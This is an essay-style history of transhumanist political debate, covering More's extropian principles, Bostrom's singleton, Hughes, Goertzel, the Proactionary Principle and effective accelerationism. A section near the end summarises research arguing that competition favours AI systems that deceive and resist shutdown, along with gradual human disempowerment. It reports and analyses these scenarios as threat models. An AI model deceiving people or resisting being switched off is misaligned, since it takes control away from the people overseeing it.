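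The revisions still gave More slightly greater room to accept steering. In 1998 he wrote that suppressing bad ideas by force is more dangerous than the ideas themselves, but in 2003 he wrote only that it can be as dangerous. He also narrowed his ban on coercion to protect "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". The ban still protects the builders who outnumber the musicians in the earlier example, because their minds are mature and sound. The musicians might claim self-protection once rising rents threaten to delete them, but More did not say whether the term covers harm from lawful competition.

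### The World Transhumanist Association

James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, suggested that More softened the wording in response to left-wing critics of technology culture, the growing number of members who were not libertarians, and the founding of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes added that More had presumably matured as a philosopher.

However, Hughes dated version 3.0 to 2000, although its copyright date is 1998. The association's founding documents can't have prompted it because they appeared in 1999, and More had given up on spontaneous order two years before the association existed. The critics are a more likely influence. One critic, the journalist Paulina Borsook, debated More on *Wired* magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism.

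According to Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, the association's founders wanted to make room for a wider range of political views and to win academic respectability. (This Bell is the Cambridge historian Duncan Bell, not the co-founder of *Extropy*.) Bostrom, Sandberg, Pearce and the feminist Kathryn Aegis had the most influence on the founding documents, though More and other leading extropians also contributed.

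The Transhumanist Declaration warned that a disaster or a war fought with advanced technology could make intelligent life extinct. It called for public debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". The Transhumanist FAQ said that a society troubled by unequal access to enhancement could fund it through taxes, for example by including genetic enhancement in social security. On the question of how posthumans would treat ordinary humans, it recommended stable democratic constitutions and, ideally, an international rule of law.

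These proposals give governments far more to do than More's did, but they are meant to address inequality, war and accidents. Nothing Hughes quotes from the documents concerns tireless or unfeeling minds outbreeding the rest. Bostrom had mentioned Hanson's colonisation race to the extropians list in 1998, so the two concerns overlapped for him, but the association did not use selection to argue for its proposals.

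Hughes thought the extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. That describes the *Principles* better than the people who argued about them, and it is unfair to the members of the extropians' mailing list, who had discussed Hanson's burned-out frontier, hostile superintelligences and the Sysop.

### Hughes's democratic alternative

Hughes objected that libertarian transhumanists cared only about individual liberty, not solidarity between posthumans and everyone else. He argued that their ideas could never inspire a mass movement, and that they had no good answer when opponents of new technology asked whether it would be safe or fairly shared. He suspected that they liked the Singularity because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action.

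Hughes wanted transhumanists to recover an older tradition that included the socialists Robert Owen and Charles Fourier and H. G. Wells, who hoped for a socialist world government. All three had expected science to transform humanity. Hughes argued that the left gave up on remaking human nature after the Nazis used eugenics and the atomic bomb showed how destructive technology could be. In 2002 he admitted that radical democratic transhumanism had no organisation of its own. Two years later he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that promoted a broadly liberal democratic form of transhumanism.

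Hughes's main concern was the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. A democratic government could narrow that gap with subsidies, but they would not stop one kind of mind from multiplying faster than another, and might even speed up selection by giving more people access to copying. Hughes faced that problem in his 2006 debate with Hanson and accepted that only global governance could protect upload wages. By then he had been criticising extropian politics for years on other grounds.

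The association also had to decide which views it would exclude. In 2000 Hughes exposed a neo-Nazi website that had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Its owner, who called himself Marcus Eugenicus, wanted a separate nation to use state coercion to breed and engineer a superior species. Participants argued over whether such a person could be a transhumanist, and the ring's organiser eventually shut it down. In February 2002 the association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. Eugenicus, too, proposed to steer posthuman evolution. More's ban on coercion was enough to rule out his plan, but people who wanted deliberate steering had to explain which aims and methods were acceptable.

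A poll of the extropians' list in February and March 2002 gives no sign that the warning had converted the membership. In it, 56 per cent of respondents described themselves as libertarian or anarchist, and another 15 per cent held alternative views that mostly favoured a minimal state. The poll came four years after version 3.0, and months after the list had argued about the Sysop and Bostrom had circulated his draft. Respondents were self-selected, and there is no earlier poll for comparison.

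### Goertzel's call for compassion

Goertzel objected to the extropians' attitude towards people who would be left behind. In his September 2000 essay, he quoted a 1993 exchange in which the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of robots. Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over. Goertzel could not reconcile this with More's picture of a superior being so healthy and confident that it overflows with benevolence.

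Goertzel saw the same contradiction in his friend Sasha Chislenko, a Russian émigré who designed software for recommending books and websites. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that sellers should charge for air and let those who couldn't pay suffocate. Yet Chislenko was unfailingly kind and gave his own ideas away. Goertzel imagined far-future despots who would sell air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and cite extropian writings to justify it.

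In the mid-1990s Goertzel had suggested on the list that compassion is an ethical universal. A few members attacked him, then returned to their earlier discussion. When his thirty free days ran out, he declined to pay the subscription. He believed compassion had been essential to the evolution of cultures and societies, so on this point he was more optimistic about selection than Bostrom. He wanted "a humanist transhumanism" because he disliked extropian ethics and thought people should oppose them whatever competition might do.

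Goertzel later rejected central control too. Bell and Taillandier cite a 2015 article of his for the charge that Bostrom's singleton is "AI vanguardism", meaning rule by an enlightened few. They attribute the charge to libertarian transhumanists, but that label fits Goertzel badly, given what he wrote in *The Extropian Creed*. His case shows that a transhumanist could distrust a central power without having faith in markets.

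### Wilson and the singularitarians

Michael Wilson is the clearest case of someone changing his politics over the nature of posthuman competition. In October 2004 he wrote on the SL4 list that several singularitarians, himself included, had "already had our former libertarian ideals gutted by the realities of posthuman existence". He thought that anyone who was still a long-term libertarian arguably didn't understand the issues yet.

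He wrote this in a message that began by praising Bostrom's essay, but, as the word "already" indicates, he had reached his view before he read it. He said that the essay covered much of what he had been trying to convey himself. The reality he had in mind, a universe filled with selfish replicators, was also close to Bostrom's.

Wilson had once trusted nobody with power over the future, but he came to rely on a small group of careful engineers. He did not become a democrat of Hughes's kind. He called legal systems a red herring, since a Singularity would abolish them or change them beyond recognition, and he thought politics in general irrelevant to the strategy. In his view, the people likely to influence the outcome had to agree on which futures they preferred and find a way to verify their choices. If Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition could not do this, he thought the threat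 from selfish replicators justified Bostrom's singleton.

Yudkowsky had made a similar move. Goertzel reports that as a boy Yudkowsky persistently lacked energy and recovered only when his parents let him run his own life. He concluded that even loving people can do great damage by trying to help, and cited this lesson as one source of his libertarianism. Yet by 2001 he was defending the Sysop, for reasons that did not depend on selection.

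Wilson's remark is good evidence about himself, but he named none of the other converts, so it is weak evidence of how many singularitarians changed their minds or why.

### The Proactionary Principle

More made his main political proposal of these years in response to people who wanted to restrict technology. In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed Leon Kass, a prominent critic of cloning, to lead his council on bioethics. The same year Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition to defend new technologies against opponents ranging from Greenpeace to the computer scientist Bill Joy. Hughes predicted that real campaigns would make the extropians deal with party politics and state support for science, and so dilute their anarchism.

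In 2004 More followed with the Proactionary Principle, which he meant to replace the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires governments to block an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. More put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity. He argued that they should rely on scientific evidence rather than popular fears and count the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harm, and that known threats should take priority over hypothetical ones. He had used the same reasoning in his 1991 case against the US Food and Drug Administration.

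More still allowed restrictions under the principle if the harm is both probable enough and severe enough, and he wanted decision-makers to consider how easily people could adapt to it. Bostrom's scenarios do poorly on probability, because they count as hypothetical and he gave no probability for them. But a future without anyone to enjoy it is as severe as harm can be, and nobody would be left to adapt.

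The main difficulty is timing. In the earlier example of daily copying, the uploads that never rest remain a small minority until a few months before they make up half the population. Someone who follows More's principle strictly would treat the danger as hypothetical for most of the time when a government could still act easily. The principle works better for technologies such as drugs, where mistakes show up in a limited number of patients and doctors can stop prescribing.

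### From boundless expansion to existential risk

Taillandier (2021) compares libertarian, liberal and conservative ways of imagining the posthuman future in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, whose title refers to More's original first principle. These visions include stories of revolutionary change, gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement, and the reduction of existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term.

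This describes the change in emphasis well, but Bostrom still hoped that posthumans would fill much of the universe, and he wanted to influence which posthumans they would be.

Bostrom's broader theory of existential risk gives a separate reason for abandoning More's politics. As Bell and Taillandier explain, Bostrom thought people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that destroys the species. Markets would not solve the problem either, because reducing a risk to distant generations earns little money today. He therefore wanted states to cooperate and held that preventing humanity's destruction could override national sovereignty. This argument undermines More's case for letting many people experiment, which assumes that somebody survives each failure and learns from it. It applies to a single engineered plague and does not depend on a premise about selection.

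Gleiberman offers a less flattering explanation in a University of Antwerp working paper. She argues that turning transhumanism's optimism into a concern with safety was a deliberate strategy for shaping policy and research, and that its proponents went on advocating the technologies they warned about. Bell and Taillandier count more than 300 million dollars invested in AI safety since 2015 by philanthropists influenced by these ideas, so there was something to gain. But Bostrom was already writing about singletons on an obscure mailing list in 1998, so the strategy is a poor explanation of where the concern came from, though it might explain why it spread.

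The idea of steering human evolution is also older than the extropians. In 1924 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that humanity should take control of its evolution, and five years later the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people gradually replacing their bodies with machinery. Both were socialists who trusted scientific planning. Bell and Taillandier trace a long shift in transhumanism from socialism towards liberalism, which the extropians took further than anyone else by rejecting nearly every institution except the market. Their trust in undirected competition was unusual in this longer history, and Bostrom returned to the older goal of controlling evolution, but without the socialism.

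More has continued to defend his own version of the philosophy. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a journal article, calls transhumanism "schismatic" and argues that his effort is futile, because Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil contradict his core tenets and have more influence.

### Effective accelerationism

The extropians' confidence has a more vocal successor in "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022, inviting others to join. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes a mixed response, with several people asking what it was. The name parodies effective altruism, the charitable movement that has funded much of the work on existential risk. In late 2023 the press identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate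 or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he started e/acc to counter people who oppose economic growth or expect AI to end in disaster.

Verdon called his computing company Extropic, which suggests that he knew the extropians' word. Others have drawn the connection more explicitly. *Turing Church's Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good (2023)* endorsed the movement, and Turing Church's host has since said he is moving from the label "transhumanist" towards "Extropian". Ecstatic Integration proposes a more indirect descent through the British philosopher Nick Land, whose 1990s accelerationism it calls a nihilist version of Californian extropianism. These commentators' judgements are based on resemblance, which does not establish that Verdon took his ideas from More.

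In politics, extropianism and e/acc both oppose central control of technology and expect open competition to do better, but the movements differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Max More called extropy a metaphor, whereas e/acc's founders appeal to thermodynamics itself and speak of following the "will of the universe". More also expected people to merge with their machines, while Verdon and his allies have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, according to a statement quoted in Memia's *symbiotic extropianism acc*.

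Early e/acc writers made their boldest departure when they told readers not to worry about creating "zombie" intelligences, arguing that minds without consciousness would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. More and Clark had declined to defend the underlying claim about selection in 1996, and Bostrom had feared that consciousness could be lost. The e/acc claim might be true, but nobody has shown it, and physics alone gives no reason to expect it, since a process can use energy very effectively without feeling anything. One reader of the early e/acc texts protested that fitting neatly into a philosophy doesn't make a claim true.

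In *Truthdig's ‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a critic of both movements places e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies because their visions of the future are almost identical. This is fair to their goals, since both hope that intelligence will spread through space. But they disagree, as More and Bostrom did, about whether competition can be trusted to produce minds worth spreading.

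### Selection among AI systems

Later versions of Bostrom's warning do not depend on uploads. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in the paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems. New systems inherit features of old ones, because developers copy their designs and train on their output. Companies adopt the systems that serve them best and drop the rest. Hendrycks expected competition between firms, and between armies, to favour systems that replace people, deceive when that helps them and resist being switched off. He proposed giving AI systems better goals, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. *The Selfish Machine*, mentioned earlier, replies to this argument.

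"Gradual Disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to Bostrom's slow scenarios. They imagine no robot uprising or sudden takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human participation. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed people to repeat them. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions depend less on people and can drift away from what people want, even while every firm and official acts sensibly. The failures also reinforce one another. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence laws, and voters who have lost their economic power will find it harder to resist.

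This argument challenges the extropian case at its strongest point. Prices coordinate people's plans, but they weight people's wants by how much money they have. If humans lose their wages, they can still direct production through the shares and land they own. But if they spend part of their income on living while AI-run firms reinvest everything, the human share will shrink, as the slower bloc's did in the earlier table. The market will still coordinate efficiently, but increasingly to meet the wants of others. How fast this happens depends on whether people keep legal control of those firms, which is determined by law rather than prices.

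Kulveit's group worry mainly that humans will lose influence, whereas Bostrom worried that nobody would be left to enjoy anything. An AI economy full of happy machines could disempower humanity completely without being a disaster by Bostrom's standard. The remedies are similar, however. Kulveit's group recommend measuring how much influence people retain, limiting the influence of AI systems and strengthening democratic control. They also see a need for international coordination, because a country that holds back may fall behind.

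### More and his critics today

In 2023 More criticised what he called "precautionary regulation" of AI. The British futurist David Wood, who blogs as dw2, replied that June in *dw2's The rise of AI (2023)*. He denied that people who fear an AI catastrophe want to stop all development or have given up hope of a wonderful outcome. He wrote that they want to steer how AI is developed and deployed, which he expected to be difficult but possible. Both men value the technology and want to avoid disaster, but they disagree over who should bear the burden of proof, as More and the advocates of precaution had in 2004.

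More has since written an essay on effective accelerationism and, in 2025, begun a series on the Singularity in his *Extropic Thoughts*, with titles including "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". In a passage that one of his readers quotes, More calls it important to discuss whether people can keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. It is unusual for him to ask about shaping the course of progress as a whole, but this doesn't mean that he now wants an authority to do it.

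Wood has come to share a fear that More has held since the 1980s. In *dw2's The Oligarch Control Problem (2025)*, notes published that December, he argues that the few people who will control the most advanced AI systems are as dangerous as the systems themselves.
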